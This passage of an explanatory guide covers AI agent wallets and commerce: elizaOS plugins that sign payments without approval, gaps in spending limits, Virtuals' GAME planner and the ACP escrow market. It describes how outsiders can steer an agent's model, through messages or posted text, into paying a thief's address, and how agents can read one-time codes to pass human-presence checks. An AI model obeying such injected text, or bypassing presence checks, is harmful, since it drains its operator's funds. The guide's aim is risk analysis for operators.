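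The complaint also accused X of extracting technical information for rival products. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's X* reports that the complaint linked these conversations to Ani, an AI companion that Musk's company xAI released in July. The plaintiffs dated the conversations to June, July and August, so at least those in August came too late to help create Ani. MEXC also mentions meetings in 2024 where, according to Walters, he had shared the company's plans. The plaintiffs said they complied with a cease-and-desist order from X, but X still would not reactivate the accounts.

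The plaintiffs expected X to rely on Section 230, a US law that protects internet companies from certain claims over what they publish or remove. According to PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, the plaintiffs argued in advance that the suspension was an attack on a competitor, not a publishing decision.

X had said the suspensions were a response to violations of its terms of service. On 22 October it asked the court to transfer the case under a clause in those terms that specifies where users may sue, according to MLex's *X seeks transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). The judge granted the request five days later because Eliza Labs had agreed to the clause, according to Law360's *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation* (2025). An operator who opens an account for an agent also accepts X's terms, so the clause may bind her too.

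The case ended without a decision on whether the suspensions were lawful. The two sides agreed in December to drop all claims, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* (2025). MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) reported on 29 December that the Texas court had dismissed the antitrust claims with prejudice, so Eliza Labs cannot bring them again.

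Sources differ on when X lifted the suspensions. ElizaOS (2025) announced in an August weekly update that X had backed down and restored the accounts. MEXC dates their return to the end of December, after about six months. Walters' comments fit the later date. He wrote on his return that the team had finished the Eliza framework and moved from the ai16z token to its successor without X, and the token move took place in November.

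The suspended accounts belonged to a company and its founder, so the suspensions are poor evidence of how X treats automated posts by an ordinary Eliza agent. They do show how much a project can depend on an account it does not control. The suspensions did not by themselves disable other operators' agents, but Eliza Labs spent half a year without its main channel. When X restored the accounts, the project's token price rose by more than 150% in a day.

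## Giving an Eliza agent a wallet, and what it spends without approval

Defaults matter more for a wallet plugin than for the X plugin because payments are irreversible. A wallet plugin can let Finch see an account and spend from it, but Ana can choose to allow only viewing. According to elizaOS, the Solana plugin accepts either a private key or, for read-only mode, just the public key. In read-only mode, Finch can discuss its $2,000 but can't send any of it.

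### Where the software keeps the key

elizaOS's *Wallet & Crypto* describes the wallet built into the 2026 software. It can generate a private key or import one that Ana already has. It then keeps the key in an environment variable while Finch is running, and in plain text in a settings file called eliza.json. Only the user account that runs Finch can open the file. elizaOS plans to offer storage in the operating system's own password store, which would take the key out of the file.

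The model cannot read the key, but other plugins in the same program can. A malicious weather plugin could copy the key and send it to the plugin's author. File permissions do not prevent this or protect a backup of Ana's server.

The wallet also has an export function, which returns the keys in plain text to any caller who provides a valid access token and explicitly confirms the request. Generating a new wallet overwrites the old key for that blockchain, and the software makes no backup. If Ana has no copy of her own, nobody can ever move the money in the old account.

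### From a balance to a signed payment

The model receives Finch's holdings as text. The code in ElizaOS's developer guide to the Solana plugin fetches them every two minutes and whenever the account changes. The wallet provider then adds a few lines to the prompt with the total value, the balance of each token, the price of SOL and the time of the last update. If the price service fails, the code reuses the last figures it saved, so the balance in the prompt may be out of date.

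When somebody writes "Send 1 SOL to alice.sol" and the model selects the transfer action, the handler calls the model again with the recent messages and the wallet's holdings to get the amount, token and recipient. Code then finds the address behind alice.sol, builds the transaction, signs it with the private key and sends it without a person's approval. The last step in elizaOS's *Operations Flow* is "Wait for confirmation", which refers to the Solana network confirming the payment after the software has sent it.

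The model can't leak a key that is hidden from it, but it can still trigger a payment like this one, because it supplies the amount and the recipient and the code signs the transaction. A thief can therefore steal funds without the key by getting his own address into the recipient field.

A swap can spend all of Finch's holdings of a token. The swap prompt accepts "all" as the amount, and one of elizaOS's sample requests is to exchange an entire holding of BONK, a joke token, for SOL.

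### The trust score and "conviction"

The Solana plugin that Gao and colleagues described in early 2025 had two limits on spending, a minimum trust score for swaps and purchase sizes set by "conviction".

The early plugin's README lists seven actions, one more than the paper. One swaps tokens, one sends tokens and one sends SOL. TAKE_ORDER places a buy order based on conviction, and another action makes swaps for a DAO. The remaining two create a new token and immediately buy some of it, one on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can issue a Solana token, and the other on fomo.fund, a similar site. The sample call for Pump.fun includes a name, a symbol, descriptions and a purchase of 0.1 SOL. An agent with this plugin could launch a token without anyone's approval if its model selected that action and the handler had no further check.

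According to the README, the trust score rates tokens and trading activity. It might keep Finch from buying a worthless token, but it doesn't measure whether the person requesting the purchase has any right to Finch's money. It also wouldn't stop a transfer of SOL to a thief, because SOL is a legitimate token. Conviction doesn't protect against such transfers either, because it sets only the size of purchases. The sample call for TAKE_ORDER contains a ticker symbol and a contract address but no conviction level, so the handler must get the level from somewhere else. If the level comes from the model, the model selects the purchase size from the amounts the code allows.

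The README also advertises "configurable transaction limits", but none of its eight settings limits an amount. The nearest is SLIPPAGE, which sets how far a trade's price may be worse than the quoted price, regardless of the trade's size. The README tells operators to set maximum amounts and daily limits themselves, and to implement a way to roll back transactions, which is impossible. In a March 2025 copy on npm, the registry from which developers install such packages, elizaOS makes the same claims about trust scores and limits.

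Both safeguards are missing from the later documentation. In the developer guide, the swap handler has the model extract the details, gets a quote from Jupiter (a service that compares Solana exchanges), and makes the swap. A May 2026 copy of elizaOS's *Solana Plugin* lists nine actions. TAKE_ORDER and the Pump.fun purchase are gone, and there is no trust-score provider. One of the nine actions sends a "raw" transaction, which is one that somebody has already put together, for any purpose.

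The code in the guide is an outline, not an exact copy of the released plugin. Its swap handler uses a variable it never defines, so it could not run as printed, and the release may still include checks that the guide's code lacks. elizaOS's explicit statements about the defaults are better evidence.

### The defaults by version

According to elizaOS's *EVM Plugin* page, the plugin "does not impose spending limits" and will execute any action the model selects. EVM stands for Ethereum Virtual Machine, the system for running smart contracts that Ethereum shares with Base, Polygon and other networks. The page tells operators to configure the agent's character carefully, but a character configuration cannot block a payment.

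| Version | Asks for confirmation | Spending cap | Permitted recipients | Who may give the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana plugin, early 2025 | No step described | None in the settings | No list in the settings | No check described |
| Solana plugin, later developer guide | No | None | No list | Anyone whose message leads the model to choose a payment |
| Solana plugin, May 2026 | No step in the swap sequence | None listed | No list | No check described |
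| Ethereum plugin, August 2025 to July 2026 | No | None | No list | Anyone whose message leads the model to choose a payment |
| Built-in wallet's signing policy, May 2026 | Above 0.01 ETH | 0.1 ETH per transaction | Optional list, empty by default, which allows everyone | No check on who asked |

For the later Solana plugin, the last column follows from the function that validates a transfer, which checks only that a private key exists. The function doesn't receive the message, so it can't distinguish Ana from a stranger. Patlan and colleagues ran experiments on what strangers can do as a result.

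elizaOS agents are meant to send payments immediately when asked. In an elizaOS sample conversation from August 2025, a user asks the agent to send 0.1 ETH to an address, and the agent replies that it will send it right away. The same exchange appears in a copy of the elizaOS documentation from July 2026. In its testing instructions, elizaOS tells developers to request a transfer of 0.001 ETH and says the correct result is for the agent to execute it. elizaOS has the same test for 0.001 SOL.

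The 2026 plugins can also start automatically. The Solana plugin starts when Ana enters a key for Helius, and the Ethereum plugin starts when she enters one for Alchemy. The wallet uses these two services to look up balances. If she adds a key only to see what Finch owns, she also gets the payment actions, though these still need a private key to work.

### What "approval boundaries" might mean

On its introductory page of August 2026, elizaOS promises something stricter. It lists wallet operations "with approval boundaries" among the Eliza app's capabilities, but does not define the phrase and refers readers to the separate packages for details. Two mechanisms in the documentation from May would fit the description.

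The built-in wallet's signing policy is a set of rules that code applies before it signs a transaction. By default, the code refuses any transaction above 0.1 ETH and allows at most 10 transactions an hour and 50 a day. Payments of 0.01 ETH or less need no approval. A person must approve any larger payment within five minutes, or the request fails.

The other is in elizaOS's *Wallet API*, which covers trades and transfers on BSC, a blockchain started by the exchange Binance. Unless a request contains "confirm: true", the software returns an unsigned transaction, and no money moves until the user signs it. But any program can write "confirm: true", so it doesn't prove that a person agreed. In a stricter mode, "user-sign-only", the software never signs for the user. This mode is one of elizaOS's recommended defaults for production, but somebody has to apply those defaults first.

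These rules seem to conflict with the Ethereum plugin's lack of limits. The signing policy probably covers only payments that pass through the wallet's signing service, which elizaOS designed for sandboxed agents, whose code cannot access the key. A plugin that reads the key directly can sign without that service, and the built-in wallet stores its Ethereum key under EVM_PRIVATE_KEY, the name the Ethereum plugin looks for. Ana can check whether her version uses the signing service by asking Finch to send 0.02 ETH on a test network, where the coins are worthless. If the payment goes through immediately, the policy is not protecting her.

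In a machine-written digest of three days of user feedback from March 2026, elizaOS reported a perception that giving an agent a wallet was too risky without enforceable limits, audit logs and session keys (temporary keys with restricted powers). The May documentation describes limits and an audit log, at least for payments that go through the signing service.

The limits have gaps even there, because they count only ETH. A USDC payment on Ethereum is a call to USDC's contract, with the amount in the call's data and zero ETH in the transaction itself. Under the published rules, a transfer of 5,000 USDC would pass the 0.1 ETH cap and need no confirmation. The list of permitted addresses has the same weakness, because the policy checks the address the transaction goes to, which is the USDC contract and not the recipient.

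Ana can close both gaps by requiring confirmation for every transaction, a setting that is off by default. The software keeps its count of recent transactions in memory, so restarting Finch probably resets the hourly and daily limits. The guide gives no limits for SOL.

### Who can still move the money

The simplest arrangement is to keep the plain key in a settings file. Finch can then spend everything, and so can Ana, any plugin in the program and anyone who copies the file, possibly including the company that rents her the server. The documentation for Doma, a blockchain platform with a command-line trading tool, compares this option with a hosted wallet. The plain key works on every network and has no spending cap, while the hosted wallet keeps the key off the disk and has a default cap of $200.

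In a hosted wallet, a company such as Privy or Turnkey keeps the key, and Finch holds only a credential for requesting signatures. Privy suggests limiting the amount per transaction or per period, the recipients, the contracts and the hours of operation. Turnkey refuses any request that no rule expressly allows, but its "root" users bypass the rules, and it warns customers never to make an agent a root user. Finch, or a thief with Finch's credential, could then spend within the rules. Ana, as root user, could spend without restriction. She depends on the company to keep the key safe and to stay in business.

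Some hosted wallets require the owner's approval for payments outside the rules. MetaMask, which makes a popular cryptocurrency wallet, offers agents a "Guard Mode" with a list of permitted recipients and a limit on how much can leave the wallet in any 24 hours. The owner must use a second login factor to approve a transaction outside those limits or to switch to the looser "Beast Mode". human.tech's wallet plugin for Eliza sends Ana a Telegram message when a payment exceeds her limit and waits for her answer.

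Eliza's own software can hand signing to a service called Steward, which approves, holds or rejects each payment. The same Wallet API includes the functions for approving held payments and changing Steward's rules. Ana has to keep the access token for these functions out of Finch's reach, or code on the agent's side could approve the agent's own payments.

A contract wallet replaces the company with a smart contract, which holds the money and pays out when enough of its owners have signed. Suppose Ana and Finch each have a key and the contract requires both signatures. Finch can propose a payment, but Ana must also sign it, and she cannot pay alone either. If either key is lost, the money is stuck, so it is more practical to keep a third key in a safe place and require any two of the three.

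An agent can spend without approval even from a wallet with several owners. Instructions for AI agents on SkillsMP, a site that collects such files, recommend a contract wallet owned by the agent and a person, in which one signature is enough, so the agent can act alone. The instructions add that the person can remove a compromised agent key and always recover the funds, but a thief with that key can empty the wallet first.

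Contract wallets can also enforce spending limits. With a tool from Polygon, the operator sets a cap for each token, such as 50 USDC, when creating the wallet. She then reviews the limits in a browser and enters a six-digit code. This starts a six-month session in which the agent can make payments within those limits without her approving each one.

A trusted execution environment is hardware that runs a program while keeping its memory secret, even from the operator of the machine. According to elizaOS, the Ethereum plugin can derive a wallet's key inside such hardware. Ana then cannot copy the key and spend the money without going through Finch, which may matter to people who have sent Finch funds. The hardware does not restrict Finch's own spending. Bardo's *Wallet Architecture*, a specification for another set of agent tools, describes the same arrangement in a hosted wallet from Privy,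 where the key never leaves the protected hardware but the agent's software gets back signed transactions.

Ana may still be able to take the funds despite the hardware. If she generated the key elsewhere and then loaded it, she still has a copy. If the hardware lets any program she installs use the key, she can install one that pays her. She can also write to Finch and ask for the money, as anyone can. To know whether Ana can take the funds, an outsider has to check how the key was made, which program can use it and whose requests that program carries out.

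All of these arrangements still require a choice between reviewing payments and trusting rules. LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent*, in which the engineering company presents its own software library, argues that an agent whose every transaction needs review is just an expensive way to generate proposals, but that spending limits and lists of permitted addresses are themselves only code. Ana can review two payments a week in a minute, but if her agent trades all night, she needs rules kept where the agent cannot change them.

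### The largest loss from a 10 ETH wallet

Suppose Finch's wallet holds 10 ETH and nothing else, and a thief gains complete control over what the model orders. With a balance *B*, a daily cap *c* and *d* days before Ana notices, the largest loss, leaving out network fees, is

loss = the smaller of *B* and *c* × *d*

Without a cap, the thief can take all 10 ETH in a single transaction. A cap of 0.1 ETH a day limits him to 0.7 ETH in a week. If the cap resets at midnight and the theft starts at noon, the seven days span eight calendar dates, so he can take up to 0.8 ETH.

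Eliza's signing policy caps each transaction at 0.1 ETH, but total spending can be higher. Payments of 0.01 ETH need no approval, so a thief can take 0.5 ETH a day by making fifty of them. Even with the hourly limit, this takes only a little over four hours. If the person approving requests confirms every one without reading it, the thief can take 5 ETH a day in fifty payments of 0.1 ETH.

| Rule | Largest loss in one day | Largest loss in a week |
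|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 ETH | 10 ETH |
| 0.1 ETH a day | 0.1 ETH | 0.7 ETH |
| Signing policy, Ana confirms nothing | 0.5 ETH | 3.5 ETH |
| Signing policy, Ana confirms everything | 5 ETH | 10 ETH |

The figures below the first row assume that every payment goes through the rule and that the thief cannot change it. A thief who has copied the private key can ignore any limit that exists only in Finch's software.

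Ana could get the same result as the daily cap without any such software. elizaOS recommends a separate wallet with limited funds, so she could put 0.7 ETH in Finch's wallet and keep the other 9.3 ETH in an account whose key has never been on the server. Finch would run out of money sooner, and she would have to top up its wallet by hand, but until she did, no mistake by the model or the plugin could cost her more than 0.7 ETH.

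## Building an agent on Virtuals: planning, wallets and paid jobs

Ana could also build Finch with tools from Virtuals, which offers planning software, a wallet and a market where agents hire one another. She can use any of these without the others. According to Virtuals Protocol's *About Virtuals*, developers can use any framework, so Finch could keep running on Eliza. Launching a token is optional too. GAME, Virtuals' own framework, differs from Eliza mainly by working towards a goal instead of waiting for messages.

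### From a goal to a function

GAME started out in video games. Virtuals Protocol's *GAME* describes a Western town on Roblox, a platform for user-made games. Ten AI characters lived there, and the player had to work out which one was the bandit and influence the others to capture him. One character was a raider called Ignacio Morales, whose goal was to cause chaos and rob the rich. The software gave his personality, the state of the game, his earlier actions and his long-term memory to a "high-level planner", which produced a task for him.

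Developers now use the same design for other agents. Ana writes a goal, a description of Finch and its world, and one or more workers. A worker is a part of the agent with its own list of functions, and a function is ordinary code that does one thing, such as publishing a post. The high-level planner picks a task and a worker to do it, then a low-level planner picks one of that worker's functions. Both planners use language models.

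To learn what a Virtuals agent can do, one has to read its list of functions, just as one has to read the plugin list for an Eliza agent, because its goal is a poor guide. Virtuals Protocol's *Virtuals Python SDK Library*, an early toolkit for programmers, includes a sample agent called Chaos with the goal "Conquer the world by causing chaos." Its functions let it pick up objects and throw fruit or furniture, and they only return a line of text.

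### One cycle for an agent told to gain followers

Suppose Ana gives Finch the goal of gaining followers among cryptocurrency traders. Finch has one worker, with functions for searching X, replying to a post and publishing a new one. Virtuals Protocol uses the same three functions in a TypeScript example. The example also has a state, a short record of current facts, here the account's name, follower count (1,000) and post count (10).

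Finch's program begins by sending the state and the function list to Virtuals' server. The high-level planner might return a plan to join busy conversations, with "reply to a popular post about SOL" as the first task. The low-level planner then selects the search function and fills in the query "SOL price". If Finch had several workers and the current one did not suit the task, the server would first send the program an instruction to switch workers.

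Ana's program runs the search and finds two posts. It updates the state and sends the server the result, a status (done or failed) and a short message. The low-level planner then selects the reply function and supplies a post's ID and the reply text, and the program publishes the reply. Some steps later Finch has 1,003 followers, and the high-level planner can keep its plan or change it. The planner cannot determine whether the reply attracted the three new followers.

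Ana would have to change two things in the example first. The follower count is fixed in the code, so the planner would always receive 1,000 unless she added code to fetch the real count. The worker's information also includes a "tweet_limit" of 15, but no code enforces it, so the low-level planner may exceed it. To enforce the limit, she would need to add a counter inside the posting function that blocks the sixteenth post.

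If Ana added a payment function, the planner could also try to buy attention. Luna, Virtuals' early showcase agent, had a payment function in the campaign described earlier. How much Luna did by itself in that campaign depends partly on who wrote the function and whether the code limited the amounts it could pay.

### How this differs from Eliza

An Eliza agent normally calls its model when it receives a message, and that message largely determines what the agent does next. A GAME agent keeps planning even without new messages. If a function fails, the planner receives the error message and can try something else. Planning this way helps with work that takes many steps, but makes the agent's next action harder to predict, because nobody requested it.

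The two frameworks overlap more than this suggests. Ana could write a timed task for Eliza that prompts its model every hour for a way to gain followers, and GAME can run one worker on a single task, such as answering a Telegram message, without the main loop. According to its description, as reproduced by Socket, the official package also offers "chat agents" for ordinary conversation.

Outsiders can influence either kind of agent. Even a GAME agent that doesn't reply to anyone may read a lot of outside text. Finch's search function returns posts that strangers wrote, and the text of those posts can reach the planner in the function's message.

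### Who can change or stop a GAME agent

Virtuals publishes the toolkit's code, but the planning happens on its own servers. In the early Python version, the program sends each planning request to an address at game.virtuals.io, along with a key that identifies the developer. Control of a GAME agent on Ana's computer is therefore divided:

| Part | Where it runs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
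| Goal and description | Ana's program sends them to Virtuals | Ana |
| Functions | Ana's computer | Ana |
| Planners | Virtuals' servers | Virtuals |
| Language model | Behind Virtuals' planning service | Ana, from Virtuals' list |

Virtuals Protocol's *GAME Python SDK Library* lists five models, with Llama 3.1 405B as the default. All five date from 2024 or early 2025, so an agent built with this version plans with a model well behind the leading models of 2026.

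Virtuals could change how the planners work, and Finch might then act differently even though Ana had changed nothing. Virtuals could not make Finch use a function that Ana had left out, because her program looks up each function name in her list and stops with an error if the name is missing. But Virtuals could still select any function on the list with any arguments, which is a risk if one of those functions sends money.

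The agent stops if Ana closes the program. With the early toolkit, it also stops with an error if Virtuals refuses her key or Virtuals' server fails. An Eliza agent's operator can replace the supplier of its model, but a GAME agent cannot plan without Virtuals unless its developer rewrites it.

Ana has less control over a hosted agent, which Virtuals runs on its own servers from her configuration. The early toolkit has a command for starting a hosted agent on X but none for stopping it. Ana could instead send a new configuration with no functions, or withdraw the agent's access to her X account. The toolkit's ready-made Telegram functions contain the bot's secret token, so Virtuals receives the token whenever a hosted agent uses them. Virtuals Protocol's *Introducing GAME* labels the hosted service, GAME Cloud, "deprecated", meaning that developers should move away from it, although the Python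 toolkit still includes a hosted agent for X.

### Defaults

A hosted agent can do nothing until Ana enables functions for it. An agent on her own computer has only the functions she writes or installs, and the early Python toolkit will not start an agent without workers. Starting this way is safer than using the Eliza plugin that adds transfers when its operator only wanted swaps.

The defaults are looser once the agent is running. The main loop in the early Python toolkit has no pause, so each step begins as soon as the last one ends. The TypeScript example sets an interval of 60 seconds, which allows up to 1,440 steps a day. For hosted agents, Virtuals Protocol sets a "main heartbeat" of 15 and a "reaction heartbeat" of 5 but doesn't give a unit. If these are minutes, the agent plans 96 times a day and checks for things to react to 288 times.

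The loop has no approval step. Ana could run the agent one step at a time, but the early toolkit fetches the planner's choice and carries it out in the same step, so she would be agreeing to each action before she knew what it was. To approve each post, she has to build a pause into the posting function.

### EconomyOS

By 2026 Virtuals offered a wider set of services under the name EconomyOS. Virtuals calls EconomyOS an operating system for agents, but it is a set of accounts and online services, not software like Windows or Linux. ETHPanda's *AI Agent 也要自己赚钱、自己付账、自己续命了* divides it into four layers. The identity layer covers the wallet, an email address, a payment card and an optional token. The capital layer is for raising and investing money, the commerce layer for trading with other agents, and the compute layer for paying for models and servers.

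Tiger Research compares such services to the business registration numbers, bank accounts and card networks that let people deal with an unfamiliar company. The comparison works less well for responsibility than for payments, because customers can use a company register to find out whom to hold to account, but cannot identify the person behind an agent from a wallet address and an inbox alone.

According to Virtuals Protocol's *EconomyOS integration guide*, everything runs from a single wallet that the agent's creator "fully owns and controls". The money is therefore Ana's, not Finch's, both legally and in practice. Privy provides the wallet by default. To let Finch spend, Ana adds a signer, a credential that can authorise transactions, and Privy asks her to confirm this once in a browser. Finch can then pay without her approval for each transaction, until she revokes the signer.

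Virtuals protects the signing key better than Eliza's built-in wallet, which keeps it in a plain-text file. ETHPanda reports that Virtuals' command-line tool stores the key in the operating system's password store, and that Privy can manage it for developers who use the toolkit. As with Eliza, hiding the key does not stop a stranger from manipulating the model into ordering a payment. Spending limits would help, but they came late. Alchemy, which also supplied wallets to Virtuals, said the company was looking forward to adding limits for each wallet, and Virtuals' guide lists such guardrails as "coming soon". By July 2026, operators could set limits in the Virtuals Console, the platform's control panel, according to Privy's instructions. If an operator sets no limit there, the agent may still be able to spend the whole balance.

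The payment card lets the agent buy from ordinary online shops. ETHPanda describes it as a virtual card for a single purchase, which the agent can get once its owner has set up an account, a payment method and a limit. Base lists commands for issuing cards, setting their limits, and extracting one-time codes and links from the agent's email. Websites often send such codes to check that the account's owner is present, so an agent that reads its own codes can pass the check when no person is there.

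An agent can also spend its earnings on the models and servers it needs. Finch would still depend on whoever runs the servers, and Ana could cut off the payments by revoking the signer or emptying the wallet, although promoters sometimes describe such an agent as keeping itself alive.

### The Agent Commerce Protocol and Butler

Agents on Virtuals hire and pay one another through the Agent Commerce Protocol, or ACP. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a separate system with the same initials, for shopping inside ChatGPT. RockawayX, an investor in Virtuals, dates the public beta of Virtuals' ACP to 3 July 2025. Virtuals launched the beta with Butler, an assistant that takes a user's request, such as a piece of research or a trade, finds a suitable agent and sets up the job.

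Jansen, one of Virtuals' founders, told Bankless that ACP was like "the SWIFT of the agent economy". SWIFT is the network banks use to send one another payment messages. Unlike SWIFT, ACP also uses contracts to hold the buyer's money until the work is finished.

An agent has to pass a test before Virtuals fully admits it. HOL's *Agent Profile joey evaluator* describes an automated evaluator that sends test jobs and checks whether the agent handles them correctly, returns data in the right form and gives consistent results. Virtuals' staff use the findings to help them decide whether to admit the agent. The test does not measure whether anybody wants to buy the service. In Print Money Lab's *ACP Agent — Episode 5* (2026), a developer recounts failing four times. On the third attempt, the evaluator reported that the agent was not connected, although the agent's own log showed a connection.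 On the fourth, the agent handled seven test jobs properly, by the developer's account, but the evaluator's report cited what the developer calls a phantom job. This is only one frustrated developer's account, and the connection may have dropped for a moment, but the result can evidently depend on technical details.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose Finch needs a short report on a new token. In the discovery stage, it searches the available services and finds Wren, another invented agent, which writes these reports for 5 USDC.

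Finch sends a request, and the two agents negotiate the price, the deadline and what the report must contain. According to Delphi Digital, ACP then stores a "Proof of Agreement" on the blockchain, so neither side can change the terms later.

The next step is escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the work is done. In ACP, a smart contract does this. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for Ethereum and compatible networks, sets out how the contract should work. At least two of the four authors are Virtuals staff. Finch creates the job, sets the budget and pays 5 USDC into the contract. Wren now knows that the money exists, and Finch cannot spend it elsewhere.

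Wren writes the report and submits it, or a reference to it, through the contract. If an evaluator then marks the job as complete, the contract pays Wren, minus any platform fee. With a hypothetical fee of 10%, Wren would receive 4.50 USDC. If the evaluator rejects the job, Finch gets its 5 USDC back.

A job can be completed and paid for without a person's approval. Privy states that agents buy through ACP with "no human approval per transaction". Privy also says the contract releases the money "when the client approves", but the client can be a program. An operator or an outside service can add a human approval step. In HOL's *Virtuals Protocol (ACP)*, a guide to hiring these agents through HOL's registry, the buyer approves the payment if the job requires it.

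### Who judges the work, and what happens in a dispute

The standard identifies the evaluator only by a wallet address, so almost anyone or anything can fill the role. MPost's *Virtuals Protocol Unveils New ERC-8183 Standard To Enable Trustless Commerce* gives several possibilities. A language model could compare Wren's report with the request. A smart contract could automatically check the answer to a calculation. A group of people or a DAO could judge an expensive job.

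The draft standard does not require ACP's evaluators to be independent, though Delphi Digital describes them that way. According to Ethereum's published text, the client can name itself as evaluator. Finch could then read Wren's report, reject it and keep both the report and the 5 USDC. If Wren's owner controls the evaluator instead, it could accept an empty page and Wren would still be paid. Both agents can see the evaluator's address before the work starts, but not necessarily who controls it.

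Neither side can appeal the evaluator's decision, because the standard sets no dispute procedure (MPost) and the job closes once the contract has paid out or refunded the money. Suppose Wren delivers a report that covers half of what Finch requested. *The Commerce Layer* (Antoine, 2026) points out, for a similar case, that a plain payment would leave the buyer with no remedy, while here the evaluator can reject the work and the client gets a refund. But the standard has no partial payment, so the evaluator must either reject the report, leaving Wren unpaid for the good half, or accept it and have Finch pay in full.

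If the evaluator does nothing, the job expires at its deadline and anyone can trigger a refund to the client, so the provider loses its fee even if the work is good. In the forum thread *ERC-8183*, a participant discussed a job on which the evaluator was not confident enough to assess the result but marked it complete anyway, which released the payment. The evaluator could only give a verdict or accept a penalty when the job expired. The participant suggested a third option, "abstain", which might hand the job to someone else.

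Developers can add some of what is missing. The standard allows "hooks", extra contracts that run before or after each stage of a job, for example to handle bidding or check reputation. A hook could require an evaluator that neither side controls. Finch's operator would have to choose a job with such a hook, or write one.

### How much of the trade is real

Two published figures for trade on Virtuals differ by a factor of about 160. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports an "Agentic GDP" of $479 million by February 2026, while Antoine reports just over $3 million in transactions between agents, across more than 3,400 agents, before the standard came out. The periods may not match exactly, but with a gap this large, the two figures probably measure different things.

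BlockEden.xyz defines Agentic GDP as the total value that agents on the platform created, exchanged and reinvested. Suppose a customer pays Finch $10 to swap $10,000 of SOL for USDC. The payment for the service is $10, but the value exchanged could be $10,010. If Finch then spends $5 of its fee on a report from Wren, and Wren spends $4 on data, the total would include those sums too. Unlike a country's GDP, this definition doesn't exclude purchases that go into making something else, so it can count the same value twice and is less like national income than the name suggests.

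Other counts are narrower but do not measure demand any better. Alchemy reports about 20,000 autonomous transactions, which could include many tiny payments. Virtuals Protocol (2026) claimed over 18,000 agents in February, but this does not show how many had customers. Jobs sent out by the automated evaluator are also transactions, though no customer wanted them.

In the same February announcement, Virtuals also promised to distribute up to $1 million a month from its own revenue to agents that sell services through ACP. It described the money as a reward for "actual production output" rather than speculation. At the full amount, three months of these payments would equal all the trade between agents that Antoine reports.

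Forkast questions whether such trade is real commerce or a sophisticated simulation, and argues that the incentives can make simulated trade profitable. Suppose Ana owns both Finch and Wren. Finch buys a worthless report from Wren for 100 USDC and, acting as its own evaluator, accepts it. The blockchain shows a completed job for 100 USDC, while Ana loses only the 10% fee, or 10 USDC. She profits if the sale raises Wren's reward by more than that. Datawallet describes another such incentive, in which activity on ACP counts towards free distributions of new tokens.

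A reasonable argument for the subsidy is that a new market has few buyers because it has few sellers, and paying early sellers can help it past that stage. Virtuals could also measure output in ways that exclude sales between agents with the same owner. Whether the subsidy makes the market grow or only adds transactions depends on how Virtuals measures output and on what happens when the payments end.

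Neither the $479 million nor the $3 million separates trade with outside customers from subsidised or circular trade, so neither shows how much people want the agents' work. For a better check, an analyst could use blockchain records to trace where each client's money came from, remove jobs whose client and provider share a source of funds, and compare trade before and after a change in the rewards. This would miss owners who hide the link between their wallets.

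A full month's reward of $1 million would be nearly twice the monthly fees that Coin Bureau reported for the whole platform, including ACP.

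## Launching a token for an agent

Ana might launch FINCH to raise money or attract attention, and she could do so before Finch existed.

### What a launch requires

In a standard launch on Virtuals, the creator connects a wallet and fills in a form. Own Your Mind's *Virtuals Protocol*, a beginner's guide, lists four mandatory fields: a picture, a name, a ticker symbol of up to six characters and a description. Links to social accounts are optional. The creator can also buy the first tokens. Documentation from the project Pear by Virtuals lists a minimum first purchase of 1 VIRTUAL and a creation fee of 100 VIRTUAL, worth about $150 when the documentation was written.

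Someone launching a token on Virtuals does not need a working agent. In April and May 2025, Code4rena ran a contest in which independent researchers looked for faults in Virtuals' smart contracts. The resulting *Virtuals Protocol Findings & Analysis Report* (2025) reproduces the contract's launch function, which takes a name, a ticker, a list of "core" types, a description, an image, four links and the size of the first purchase. None of these has to lead to a running program. One test launched a token with the description "cat memecoin" and four blank links. A launch template from Virtuals Protocol likewise lists only the agent's details and enough money as requirements. It allows ten minutes for a simple launch, and most of its steps are purchases and announcements.

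In late 2024, a token could launch before its agent had its main abilities. Four Pillars reported that as a token's market value rose, Virtuals unlocked features for the agent, such as posting on X and holding a wallet.

The fee of 100 VIRTUAL matches the 2025 contract, under which a test launch with 200 VIRTUAL left 100 for the first purchase, but it is only partly right for late 2026. Coin Bureau checked the charges against Virtuals' documentation on 7 October 2026 and found no base fee for creating an agent on the platform. The documentation for issuing a token through EconomyOS still showed 100 VIRTUAL in its example, and optional extras cost 10 or 100 VIRTUAL each.

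### How the bonding curve sets the price

At first, buyers trade with a contract that holds the tokens and sets their price by a formula, called a bonding curve. Metaplex's *Launch Types*, which describes a curve of this type on another platform, gives the rule:

*x* × *y* = *k*

Here *x* is the amount of VIRTUAL in the pool, *y* is the number of tokens left in it, and *k* stays constant. The price per token for a very small purchase is *x*/*y*. If *x* started at zero, so would the price, so the contract starts with a notional reserve of VIRTUAL that exists only in the calculation.

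The settings that Code4rena published list a supply of 1 billion tokens. The notional reserve is less certain. According to Pear by Virtuals, a creator who spends 2,000 VIRTUAL gets 24.8% of the tokens, and one who spends 42,000 gets 87.4%. These percentages match a reserve of 6,000 VIRTUAL and a 1% fee. The token amounts in one of Code4rena's tests imply a reserve of 3,000 instead, so the reserve is a setting that can differ between versions.

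With a reserve of 6,000, *k* is 6 trillion, and the curve runs as follows, leaving out fees:

| VIRTUAL paid in | Tokens left | Price of a million tokens, in VIRTUAL | Market value of the whole supply, in VIRTUAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 million | 6 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 857.1 million | 8.17 | 8,167 |
| 6,000 | 500 million | 24 | 24,000 |
| 42,000 | 125 million | 384 | 384,000 |

By the last row, the price has risen 64-fold. The whole supply has a market value of 384,000 VIRTUAL, although buyers have paid in only 42,000.

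If the first buyer spends 1,000 VIRTUAL, he gets about 142.9 million FINCH. At the final price his tokens are worth about 54,900 VIRTUAL, but he can't sell them all at that price because each sale lowers it. If he sells everything just before the curve ends, the tokens in the pool rise from 125 million to 267.9 million. *x* falls from 48,000 to 22,400, and he receives the difference, 25,600 VIRTUAL.

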